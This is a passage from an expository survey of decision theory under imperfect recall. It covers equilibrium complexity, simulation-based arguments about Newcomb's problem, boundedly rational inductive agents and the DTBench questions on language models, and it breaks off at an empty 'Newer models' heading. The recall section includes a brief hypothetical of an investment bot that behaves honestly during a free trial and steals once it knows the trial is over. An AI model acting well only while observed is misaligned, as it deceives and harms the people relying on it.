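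In 2024, Tewolde and colleagues found a better result for games with a limited number of actions at each information set. The agent can improve her policy at one information set at a time until no such change would raise her expected payoff by more than a chosen tolerance. Each change raises her expected payoff by more than that tolerance, so the process must end. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, it ends within 100 changes. If she wants fifty correct decimal places, it could take longer than the age of the universe. They also proved that the high-precision problem is complete for PLS, a class of problems that can be solved by repeated improvement but may need a huge number of steps.

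CDT with GT requires only the weaker condition that the payoff polynomial has no upward slope in the direction of any action. In 2023 Tewolde and colleagues showed that the policies meeting this condition are exactly what optimisation theory calls the polynomial's Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves a policy in the direction of steepest improvement, stops at such points because it uses only the slope.

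Such a point need not be a peak. In the game above, suppose the agent always chooses C and would choose X later, which earns her nothing. If she deviates once to L, she still earns nothing because she will choose C next time. If she deviates once to R, she will then choose X, which earns nothing after an immediate R. Under CDT, she therefore has no reason to change. But if she shifts a small probability e from C and divides it equally between L and R, her expected payoff rises by 5e²/4. With e = 0.01 the gain is 0.000125, although the slope at e = 0 is zero. Under EDT, she would reject the policy because choosing L and R half the time each would earn 1.25.

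Finding any one CDT equilibrium to high precision is complete for CLS, a class that researchers believe is smaller than PLS. At moderate precision, gradient ascent finds one quickly, however many actions the agent has. But deciding whether an equilibrium of either kind reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, because the best policy is always such an equilibrium.

### Several forgetful players

With more than one player, the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing her whole policy while the others keep theirs. When players forget, such an equilibrium may not exist. Tewolde and colleagues adapt an earlier example to show this with a penalty shoot-out. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before kicking, when she no longer remembers her first choice. She does worst if the two choices differ. The goalkeeper jumps left or right.

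If the goalkeeper favours one side, the shooter should always aim at the other, and the goalkeeper should then switch. If he jumps each way half the time, she should still pick one side and stick to it, since tossing a coin at each choice risks a mismatch. Sticking to one side raises her expected payoff from 0 to 1, but he should then always jump to that side, so no pair of policies is stable. She could solve the problem by tossing one coin and using the result for both choices, but she would have to remember it.

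If the shooter can reconsider only one of her two choices at a time, tossing a coin at each is stable, because changing either one alone doesn't help her. This is an equilibrium under both EDT and CDT, which agree whenever no player passes through the same information set twice. If both of her choices belong to one information set, she can change them together under EDT, and for some payoffs no EDT equilibrium exists.

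Nicolas Lambert and colleagues proved in 2019 that CDT equilibria always exist. Tewolde and colleagues give a proof that also helps establish how hard they are to find. It uses a rule that, at each information set, shifts probability towards the actions that are better, according to CDT, than the current mixture. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves some set of policies unchanged, and that set is a CDT equilibrium. Finding one is PPAD-complete, where PPAD is a class of problems that also includes finding Nash equilibria in ordinary games where nobody forgets.

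Deciding whether a Nash or EDT equilibrium exists is much harder. This problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which means it is among the hardest questions of the form "is there a policy such that, for every possible reply, ...?" Researchers believe these problems would remain hard even for someone who could solve any NP problem instantly. The result holds even for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss.

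| Policy sought | One player | Several players |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, or Nash equilibrium | Always exists; NP-complete to decide whether it reaches a target | May not exist; Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide |
| EDT equilibrium | Always exists; PLS-complete to find if actions are limited | May not exist; Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide |
| CDT equilibrium | Always exists; CLS-complete to find | Always exists; PPAD-complete to find |

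All these results allow a small error. Exact solutions are harder still, partly because some simple games have only equilibria with irrational probabilities.

### Whose utility should the agent count?

The 2023 paper calculates the gain from a change as the agent would see it on reaching an information set, while the 2024 paper uses the gain in ex ante utility. Suppose an agent reaches a side branch once in a thousand games and makes a choice there that lowers her utility by 1. Changing that choice gains her 1 from the point of view of the branch, but raises her ex ante utility by only 0.001.

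Tewolde and colleagues accept that the first figure may suit people, who care about their present selves. They argue that an AI system or a team should care about how its actions affect the whole enterprise, even if each part controls only one decision. A team with a common goal can count as one forgetful player. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) mentions bidding in bridge, where partners who can't see each other's cards are like one person who looks at one hand and then forgets it.

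They also have a technical reason for measuring the gain ex ante. To calculate the gain from inside the game, the agent divides by the expected number of visits to her information set. If this number is tiny, the division magnifies small errors, and if it is zero, she needs beliefs about a situation she thought impossible. The 2023 paper could therefore place the search for CDT equilibria in CLS only for games with a known minimum for every positive expected number of visits. The ex ante version needs neither this condition nor a separate rule about beliefs. But it makes the test for approximate equilibria more lenient, so with a tolerance of 0.001, the worse choice on the side branch would pass.

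### How much recall is worth

A designer might prefer to give the agent a better memory. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as the player's payoff with perfect recall divided by her payoff without it. Perfect recall lets the player remember everything she once knew but gives her no other information. The absentminded driver would earn 4 with perfect recall instead of 4/3, so the value of recall is 3.

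Recall can be worth far more. In one of their games, a player must choose Left for the first half of the rounds and Right for the second half, and he earns 1 only if he makes no mistake. If he can't remember any earlier round, he can do no better than toss a fair coin each time. Over ten rounds, he then succeeds with probability 1/1,024, whereas with recall he always succeeds.

For a single player who chooses optimally, Berker and colleagues proved that recall has value only if she may revisit an information set or if chance affects the game. Otherwise, she can plan all her actions in advance. They also give upper limits on the value of recall, one of which, for games without chance, uses the path to the best outcome. If the player mixes her actions in the proportions that this path requires, she follows it with some probability, and recall can multiply her payoff by at most the inverse of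 that probability. The driver's path has one "continue" and one "exit", so mixing them equally succeeds a quarter of the time, and recall can multiply his payoff by at most 4.

When other players are involved, better memory can make everyone poorer. For example, Alice may let an investment bot handle her money after a free trial. If the bot can't tell whether the trial is over, stealing is too risky because it would probably be caught during the trial, so it behaves honestly and both sides profit. A bot with perfect recall would behave well in the trial and steal afterwards, so Alice would leave and both would lose that profit.

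Recall can hurt even a lone player if she accepts any equilibrium instead of the best one. In another example, the forgetful player has one equilibrium, worth 1. With recall she gains a second, worth almost nothing, in which she avoids a good branch because she expects to choose badly there. Neither theory rules out the bad choice, because she never reaches that branch. Berker and colleagues exclude such equilibria by requiring policies to remain nearly optimal when the player takes every action with some small probability.

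Deciding what an agent should remember is also hard. If a designer can split only a few information sets into smaller ones, choosing the splits that most increase the agent's expected utility is NP-hard, even if the best policy in each resulting game can be found instantly.

### What this means for a designer

In 2024 Tewolde and colleagues asked whether their results make CDT more suitable for agents with limited computing power. A policy that satisfies CDT is easier to find, but this is because more policies satisfy it, including bad ones such as always pressing Right in Conitzer's three-awakening game. In games where no information set recurs, CDT is no easier. A designer who improves a policy by gradient ascent will also tend to end at a CDT equilibrium, whichever theory she favours.

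Experiments suggest that searching for CDT equilibria often works well. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, built 61 test problems. One is a version of the game Battleship in which the player forgets every miss, which models a medical system that must delete its records of unsuitable blood donors. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, finished only on the smaller problems. Methods that search for CDT equilibria handled games with millions of positions, and they found the best policy in the reported cases where Gurobi finished. However, the researchers constructed a game in which these methods end up with a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

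The fastest methods were forms of regret matching, which chooses actions in proportion to how much better they would have done so far. Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues (2025) proved in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* that one variant, which resets negative regrets to zero, gets within e of a CDT equilibrium in a number of steps at most polynomial in 1/e. The original version, which keeps negative regrets, can take exponentially long.

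For small games, a designer can prove that a policy is optimal. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, 2026) compute an upper limit on the payoff and tighten it until a policy reaches it. On random games with three actions at each information set and payoff polynomials of degree four, this took 0.02 seconds for two information sets and about 44 minutes for nine. Gradient ascent from random starting points found the proven optimum in 71% to 88% of runs, depending on the size of the game. In some games it succeeded only about 1% of the time, so a designer who relies on it should start from many policies and keep the best result.

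## Treating the predictor as someone who simulates you

The usual argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem relies on the agent being unable to affect what is in box B. But the predictor might predict her choice by simulating her in enough detail that the simulation has the same thoughts and sees the same boxes. In that case, when she looks at the boxes, she can't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causally affects what is in box B, because the predictor fills it if and only if the simulation takes only box B.

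### Taking one box for causal reasons

Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be either. Taking only box B gains the original $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and costs $1,000 if she is the original. For a causal decision theorist, the expected gain from taking one box is therefore

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

She takes one box without treating her choice as evidence of anything.

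Neal accepts this argument for predictors that actually simulate people. He calculates that under EDT, the advantage of taking one box is close to $999,000 if the predictions are almost always right. This is twice the advantage under CDT, because an evidential decision theorist counts what both instances of her will do, while a causal decision theorist counts only what this instance does.

The argument also works only if the simulated agent cares about the original's money. The simulation will probably end soon after she chooses, so if she cares only about herself, her choice matters to her only if she is the original. A causal decision theorist would then take both boxes. Neal finds it unrealistic that the simulated agent wouldn't care about the original, since she thinks almost exactly as the original does and is never sure that she isn't the original.

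### A predictor that is right 75% of the time

Cooper and colleagues extend the argument to a less accurate predictor, which tosses a fair coin. After heads, it fills box B or leaves it empty at random, so it is right half the time. After tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box according to her choice, so it is always right. This makes it 75% accurate overall.

This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, because the agent chooses once after heads and twice after tails. A thirder gives each of the three possible instances a probability of 1/3, so she has credence 1/3 in being the simulation. A halfer gives tails a probability of 1/2 and splits it equally between the two tails instances, so her credence is 1/4.

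| Belief rule | Credence in being simulated | Causal advantage of one box |
|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | about $332,667 |
| Halfing | 1/4 | $249,250 |

Both take one box, but only the thirder's figure matches the ex ante comparison. In advance, always taking one box is worth $750,000 and always taking both is worth $251,000, a difference of $499,000. The thirder faces the choice 1.5 times on average, and 1.5 × $332,667 is about $499,000.

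The two rules lead to different choices if box A holds $400,000. Always taking one box is still worth $750,000, while taking both is worth $650,000. The thirder calculates that taking one box is better by about $66,667, and takes one. The halfer calculates the advantage of one box as 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000, and takes both.

### Several simulations

A predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run several and follow the majority. Neal considers three simulations of an agent who takes one box with probability p each time. She has credence 1/4 in being the original. If she is one of the simulations, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Taking one box is therefore better by

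3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − 1/4 × $1,000.

This equals zero when p is about 0.99983, so she should take both boxes roughly once in 6,000 times. On average, this earns her eight cents more than always taking one box.

The formula also allows a worse outcome, in which the original gets $1,000. If she expects every other instance of her to take both boxes, her own choice can't change the majority, so she takes both too. Believing that she may be a simulation therefore doesn't determine whether she takes one box nearly always or never.

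### Dependants and dependence functions

Piccione and Rubinstein showed that CDT with generalised thirding (GT) permits the ex ante optimal policy, but their result covers only problems in which everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of her. Cooper and colleagues asked whether every Newcomb-like problem can be recast in that form.

In their framework, a problem passes through a series of states until it ends and the agent receives her utility. Each state before the end belongs to a *dependant*, a part of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy, whether or not the agent causes it. A dependant can be the agent at the moment of choice, a predictor or a twin. A *dependence function* F gives the dependant's policy for each policy the agent might follow. If the agent takes one box with probability p, an exact copy does so with probability F(p) = p, while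 the 75% accurate being fills box B with probability F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

"Ex ante optimal" here means best in the evidential sense, given everything the agent's policy indicates about the dependants. A causal decision theorist who plans ahead could disagree. If the being predicted her choice from her DNA at birth, no commitment she made later would affect the prediction.

### Twins who think alike

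Cooper and colleagues test the idea on a prisoner's dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory of the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. Dorothea's payoffs are:

| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

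The twins reason similarly, but Theodora is less decisive. Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

F(p), the probability that Theodora cooperates when Dorothea cooperates with probability p, rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when she always cooperates. Exactly the same probability would result if Theodora simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion, then copied the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. The majority cooperates with probability 3p² − 2p³, so Theodora would cooperate with probability 1/6 + (2/3)(3p² − 2p³), which equals F(p).

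Three simulations on each of two occasions, together with the original, make seven instances of Dorothea. By GT, she has credence 1/7 in being the original and 6/7 in being a simulation. She can then work out the causal effect of cooperating:

- **If she is the original**, cooperating costs her 2, whatever Theodora does.
- **If she is a simulation**, her choice matters only if the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then raises Theodora's chance of cooperating on that occasion by 2/3. This is worth 3 to the original, but only if Theodora also cooperates on the other occasion, which has probability F(p).

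Overall, cooperating is better than defecting by

(1/7) × [24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2].

Judged in advance, Dorothea's policy is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)². The slope of this is 24p(1 − p)F(p) − 2, the expression in brackets, so cooperating looks better exactly when cooperating a little more often would raise her ex ante payoff. She has no reason to change her policy in three cases:

| Chance of cooperating | Average payoff |
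|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available and the second is the worst. Always defecting is stable because one simulation can't change the majority by itself, which is also why always taking both boxes is stable against Neal's majority predictor.

### Which dependence a simulation can reproduce

An exact model like this one exists if and only if each of the dependant's action probabilities can be written as a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities with no negative coefficients. Theodora's chance of cooperating passes the test, because it can be rewritten as

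(1/6)(1 − p)³ + (1/2)p(1 − p)² + (5/2)p²(1 − p) + (5/6)p³.

Simulation cannot implement some simple functions. Suppose a dependant is meant to cooperate with probability 4p(1 − p), so that it always cooperates if the agent randomises evenly and never does if she always defects. However many simulations the dependant ran, an agent who randomises evenly would sometimes defect in all of them, and the dependant could not then distinguish her from one who always defects.

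It might seem simpler to drop the sampling. A predictor with the agent's source code could read off the probabilities directly, and an agent who might be the prediction could imagine her whole policy passing through F. Cooper and colleagues show that this fails in a version of the Adversarial Offer. The seller acts as if she had run the buyer's program four times:

- If every run picks the same box, she puts $3 in the other one.
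- If every run refuses, she puts $3 in a box at random.
- If the runs differ, she leaves both boxes empty.

The buyer's best policy is to buy about 4.6% of the time, choosing the same box in about 79% of those cases. But if he imagines his whole policy passing through F, this policy is unstable, because he always has a reason to switch to the box he chooses less often, whether he is the buyer or the prediction. The policy is stable if he imagines that only one of the four sampled choices is his.

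### When there is no exact model

In a second version of the twins' problem, a drug makes Dorothea choose at random one time in five, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects the probability that Theodora cooperates on both occasions to be the same, so F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1) on each occasion. Dorothea's best policy is to try to cooperate every time. No exact model exists, because √(0.8p + 0.1) is not a polynomial in p.

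One solution uses a series of approximate models. Theodora might simulate Dorothea N times, note how often she cooperates, and apply F to that frequency. As N grows, the model approaches the true dependence. In this example, CDT permits only the best policy once N is large enough. Such a series exists whenever F is continuous, meaning that small changes in the agent's policy never make the dependant's policy jump.

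In any such series, some of the policies CDT permits approach the best ones. But a series can also lead to bad policies. An approximation can stay very close to F while rising and falling in many tiny waves, and the payoff may be flat at the top and bottom of each wave. CDT permits policies where the payoff is flat, so someone who chose the waves carefully could make almost any policy look acceptable.

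The other solution is to model only small departures from the policy the agent expects to follow. This is enough because CDT compares single acts while holding the rest of the agent's behaviour fixed. The solution works if F is differentiable, meaning it has a well-defined slope everywhere. If Dorothea expects always to try to cooperate, she needs to be simulated only once on each of Theodora's occasions. Dorothea then has credence 1/3 in being herself and 2/3 in being a simulation, and cooperating looks better by 2/3 × 1.2 − 1/3 × 1.6, or about 0.27.

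The drawback is that the number and kind of simulations now depend on the agent's policy, although her policy doesn't cause them. The model was supposed to replace this sort of non-causal dependence with causation, but some of this dependence remains.

### Generalised Generalised Thirding

Cooper and colleagues also offer a rule that needs no simulations. *Generalised Generalised Thirding* (GGT) gives each dependant a weight ρ and a transformation τ. If the agent moves her policy π slightly towards an action a, the dependant's policy moves from F(π) towards τ(a), at ρ times the rate. In symbols, for a small shift e,

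F(π + e(a − π)) ≈ F(π) + eρ[τ(a) − F(π)].

The agent's credence in being at a state is proportional to the expected number of visits to that state times the weight of the dependant there. If she is that dependant, she assumes that choosing a makes it act according to τ(a). For exact copies, setting the weight to 1 and having τ leave her action unchanged gives ordinary GT.

In the second twin problem, one valid choice of weights is 0.8 for the drugged Dorothea and 2 for each of Theodora's two occasions. Dorothea then has credence 0.8/4.8 = 1/6 in being herself. By cooperating, she loses 2 if she is herself and gains 0.6 if she is Theodora, so her expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6.

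| Approach | What F must be | What CDT permits |
|---|---|---|
| Exact simulation model | A polynomial with no negative coefficients | Every policy from which the payoff has no upward slope |
| Series of approximate models | Continuous | Policies that approach the best ones, and sometimes others |
| Local simulation model | Differentiable | Every policy from which the payoff has no upward slope |
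| GGT | Differentiable | Every policy from which the payoff has no upward slope |

The exact model, the local model and GGT therefore always permit the best policy but, as with exact copies, don't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, had reached a similar result for agents without memory in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*. SIA, the self-indication assumption, is another name for GT, and a UDT policy is one that is best ex ante. Taylor showed that a policy must be stable under CDT with SIA to be the best, but that this stability isn't sufficient.

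### Problems that no such belief can solve

If F can jump, then in some problems no reasonable belief leads a causal decision theorist to the best policy. In one, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it expects the agent to drink with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to her, not drinking 0, and drinking poisoned wine −100, so her best policy is never to drink.

Suppose she expects to follow that policy. If she is the prediction, her choice makes no difference, because the original won't drink anyway. If she is the original, the wine is safe and drinking gains her 1. She therefore wants to drink, so the best policy is unstable.

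The proof covers every rule for self-locating belief that meets two conditions. First, the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of her that may exist, and thinks this copy is more likely to take an action if she chooses it. Second, she gives no credence to situations that her policy rules out, such as facing poisoned wine when she never drinks. Both conditions are hard to reject. A predictor that ran the agent a limited number of times couldn't set this trap, since it would usually miss a one-in-a-million chance of drinking, but a predictor that read the chance from her source code could.

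The results also require dependants to randomise independently. Cooper and colleagues show why with another version of the Adversarial Offer, in which the seller simulates the buyer once. If the simulation picks a box, she puts $3 in the other one, and if it refuses, she puts $3 in a box at random. If the buyer and the simulation can randomise independently, the buyer does best by choosing a box at random, which earns him 50 cents on average. Choosing at random is also the only policy that CDT with GT permits.

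If the original and the simulation can't choose independently, the buyer does best by refusing. But when he expects to refuse, he thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, so if he is the original, he expects to gain 50 cents by buying. If he is the simulation, his choice doesn't matter, because the original will refuse. So he buys if he gives any credence to being the original. Starting from other beliefs about what he will do doesn't stop him from buying, because the box he thinks he is less likely to choose always looks worth the price.

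This matters for the original sale, in which the seller can predict any random choice the buyer makes. Believing that he may be a simulation doesn't protect such a buyer. A program that draws its random numbers from a stored list is in this position if the seller copies the list along with the program.

### Why would she think she is a prediction?

The argument is much less convincing if nobody has simulated the agent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that a reliable predictor must in effect contain a copy of the agent. She could base her choice on anything, such as whether a childhood friend's name has an odd or even number of letters, so a predictor that is always right would have to know everything about her that could affect her choice. Aaronson presented an earlier version of this argument in *Dude, it’s like you read my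 mind* (2005), and a reader objected that prediction might not require complete emulation.

Neal thinks a predictor would have to simulate the agent to be nearly perfect, because her choice might depend on which memory happens to surface or whether a pencil breaks. A moderately accurate predictor wouldn't need to. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians where a predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps by using church membership lists or bowling scores. Since nobody has simulated the agent, Neal thinks she should take both boxes. He also assumes that a detailed simulation would be conscious. If it were not, she would know she was the original, and he would again recommend taking both boxes.

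Cooper and colleagues suggest that whether an agent identifies with something might depend only on how that thing behaves. If the prediction is certain to match her choice, she could treat it as an exact copy of herself, even if it has no thoughts. This is more plausible for a perfect predictor than for one that uses bowling scores, which are only loosely correlated with what she does.

The required beliefs can also conflict with what Dorothea sees. If the twins wear differently coloured shoes, she can look down and see which twin she is. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that if she then rules out being Theodora, CDT may not permit the best policy. They therefore allow her to give credence to being something whose observations differ from her own, which is hard to accept as an ordinary belief about who she is.

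The results also don't settle how confident she should be that she is the simulation. The 75% accurate being might toss a coin to decide whether to simulate her, or always simulate her and reverse the result a quarter of the time. Under GT, her credence in being the simulation is 1/3 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, yet each policy has the same ex ante value in both cases. If the being does neither, she has no evidence for either figure over the other. Cooper and colleagues do require that her beliefs not depend on the payoffs, so she can't believe whatever would be most profitable. But when the being doesn't actually simulate her, these credences seem more like a way to get the right answers from CDT than like estimates of whether she is the simulation.

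The belief has a much better basis when the agent is software that a predictor can copy and run first. Neal leaves open whether such a program should make the same choice as a person, partly because it is unclear whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

Other theories let the agent's choice affect the prediction even when she has no doubt about who she is. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe functional decision theory (FDT) as a form of CDT in which the agent chooses the rule she follows instead of a single act. In Newcomb's problem, that rule determines both her choice and the prediction, so against a perfect predictor the advantage of one box is $999,000. In the simulation argument, she affects either the prediction or the original's choice, but never both. FDT also has a drawback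 in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where it requires a logical kind of causation in which changing what a program computes in one place changes what it computes everywhere, even without any physical influence between those places.

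## Agents that learn what pays, and language models asked about Newcomb's problem

The theories so far require an agent to choose the option that is best by its own standards, and they assume it can work out which option that is. Standard decision theory goes further and assumes logical omniscience, meaning the agent knows every logical and mathematical truth that bears on its choice. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) drop this assumption and ask how an agent with limited computing power should learn to choose over a long series of decisions.

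### Two troubles with knowing everything

Suppose an agent can take a sure payment of 0.6 or a bet that pays the 10^100-th binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Under standard theory, the agent should calculate the digit and bet if it is 1, but probably no computer could do the calculation. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible, because the digit looks as likely to be 0 as 1. That reasoning is inconsistent with standard theory, which assumes the agent is omniscient and so never unsure about a mathematical fact.

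The second problem is a contradiction that arises when the agent's environment contains a description of the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with a simplified version of the two-box sale. A safe option gives a reward of 1/2. A risky option gives 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knows everything and always picks the better option cannot exist here. If it were going to choose the safe option, it would know that the risky one gives 1, so it would choose the risky one. If it were going to choose the risky option, it would know that this gives 0, so it would choose the safe one.

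Oesterheld and colleagues ask only that the agent learn to choose well in the long run. They don't offer a rule for making the best use of ten hours on a particular computer, and they think a general rule of that kind is impossible.

### Promises and tests

In each round, the agent faces a finite set of options. It picks one, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not specify the rewards the other options would have given.

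The agent has a list of hypotheses to consider, such as every program that runs within a certain time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it. A *boundedly rational inductive agent*, or BRIA, meets two requirements:

- **It doesn't overestimate.** In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- **It has grounds for ignoring big promises.** The agent rejects a hypothesis whenever the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If it does this infinitely often, it must also test the hypothesis infinitely often by taking the recommended option, and the results must count against the hypothesis.

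The results count against a hypothesis if its record falls without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it. The record is the sum, over all tests, of

reward received − reward promised.

If a hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.8 but the average reward is 0.5, its record after 100 tests is about −30. The record stays at zero for a hypothesis that correctly predicts 0.3, even if the actions it recommends are poor.

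Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to repeated bets on π. In round t, the agent can take a sure payment x, which varies from round to round, or a bet that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π. If it can't predict these digits better than chance, it should bet when x is below 1/2 and take the payment when x is above 1/2.

The first requirement doesn't guarantee this by itself, because an agent could always bet and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, which would be right on average. But the hypothesis "take x, and expect x" always yields the reward it predicts, so its record never falls, and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least x.

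The next hypothesis is "bet, and expect 0.49". The tests pay 1/2 on average, so its record rises by about 0.01 per test, and the agent must eventually stop rejecting it too. The same holds for 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the long run, the agent's estimate can't stay below the larger of x and 1/2.

The agent must not overestimate, so it has to earn that much on average, which it can do only by choosing the better option in almost every round. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, it ends up earning an average of 0.625 per round, whereas always betting or always taking the payment would earn 0.5.

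Without the promises, an agent could repeat whatever policy has earned the most, but its tests of those policies might be unfair. Suppose the options are numbers and the reward is the number chosen. If the agent happens to test "take the largest" only in rounds where every number is small, a worse policy tested in rounds with larger numbers will look better. A promise can vary with the available options, so testing a hypothesis in rounds with low rewards doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

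### Building such an agent with an auction

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by constructing one. Each hypothesis has an account and in every round bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is smaller. The highest bidder chooses the agent's option, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money.

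Every hypothesis also gets an allowance. In round n, for example, hypothesis number i could receive 1/(n × i²). These payments add up to infinity for each hypothesis, so even one that has run out of money can eventually afford another test. But the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, and the agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowance. With this formula, the allowance totals about 24 over the first million rounds, so the average overestimation is at most 0.000024 per round.

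The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some excess is unavoidable except in trivial cases. If the agent could run within the same time limit, a hypothesis could calculate the agent's next choice, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting that hypothesis without ever testing it.

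### What the agent is sure to learn

If every round has an option that guarantees some minimum reward, and a BRIA can efficiently identify that option and the minimum, then in the long run its average reward will be at least the average guaranteed minimum. Oesterheld and colleagues describe this as immunity to schemes for extracting money. The immunity is weaker than critics of causal decision theory might want, because the theorem doesn't limit how many early rounds the agent may lose while it learns.

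A similar theorem shows that if one option in each round is a lottery whose average payoff the agent can efficiently compute, a BRIA will do at least as well as always taking that lottery. This holds for truly random payoffs and for payoffs based on fixed sequences the agent can't predict, such as the digits of π.

In Newcomb's problem, a BRIA learns to take one box. With a perfect predictor and rewards scaled so that $1,001,000 counts as 1, an agent that follows the hypothesis "take one box, and expect 0.999" always receives at least that much. Whenever the agent tests a hypothesis that predicts more for taking both boxes, it receives about 0.001. In the reduced sale, the agent learns to take the safe option for the same reason. Oesterheld and colleagues note that BRIAs generally act as EDT recommends in such problems, without calculating conditional expectations.

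A two-boxer could object that this begs the question, because the criterion depends only on what the agent received, not on what it would have received by acting differently. The usual standard for learning agents depends on both. It requires the agent's average *regret*, the gap between its reward and the reward the best option would have given, to shrink to zero. In the reduced sale, though, an agent that cannot randomize unpredictably has a regret of 1/2 whichever option it takes. If it takes the safe option, it gets 1/2 when the risky one would have given it 1. If it takes the risky option, it gets nothing when the safe one would have given it 1/2.

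An agent that can randomise unpredictably can reduce its regret to zero, but this may cost it money. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent takes option A with probability p. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B always pays p/4 more than A:

| Probability of A | Average reward | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Minimising regret means always taking B, which earns the least. Committed two-boxers may accept this, as they accept leaving Newcomb's problem with $1,000. Oesterheld and colleagues grant that artificial agents can almost always randomise in practice, but they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on that ability.

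### Two learners facing each other

In the last theorem, two BRIAs play the same game against each other in every round. In the long run, each receives at least as much as it could guarantee itself by always choosing the same action. Conversely, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than this, there are two BRIAs whose behaviour settles arbitrarily close to that pattern.

This includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Each player can guarantee itself 0.3 by defecting. In the proof's construction, both agents estimate, say, 0.5 in every round. They nearly always cooperate and get 0.7. In a few rounds, picked by a shared random signal, one agent tests the hypotheses that predict more than 0.5, and the other defects, which is the worst reply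 for the agent doing the testing. The hypothesis "defect, and expect 1" therefore gets 0.3 whenever it is tested, and its record falls by 0.7 each time, so the agent can go on rejecting it forever.

Similar theorems about repeated games have long existed, but they rely on players fearing future retaliation. A BRIA aims only for its reward in the current round. Some better-known learning methods, including regret minimisation, always end up defecting here.

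The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. The proof constructs two agents whose tests and punishments fit together, and nothing suggests that separately designed agents would fit together as well. The theorem also allows patterns of play in which both agents do barely better than if they always defected.

### A test for language models

Language models don't learn by running auctions between hypotheses, so these theorems have little bearing on them. In 2024, Oesterheld and a different group of co-authors, without Conitzer, published a set of questions, now called DTBench, to find out how language models reason about Newcomb-like problems. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 537 handwritten multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld.

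Of these questions, 407 test capability, for example by asking what CDT recommends in a given scenario, and have objectively correct answers. Random guessing would score 40%, and a perfect reasoner should score close to 100% because a second expert checked every answer. The other 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether the model would take one box, and have no agreed answers. Separating the two kinds lets researchers check whether a model takes one box only because it doesn't understand the case for taking two.

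Among the models of 2024, those with better capability scores tended to agree more with EDT. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder* reports that one-boxing also correlated with higher scores on two general measures of ability: the MMLU exam and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, adapted the method and collected 5,760 answers. The models favoured EDT 84% of the time on average. But they answered 94% of the questions about EDT correctly and only 49% of those about CDT, so some of them may have favoured EDT because it was the theory they could apply. That can't fully explain the 2024 result, in which the models that understood both theories better favoured EDT more.

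### Newer models

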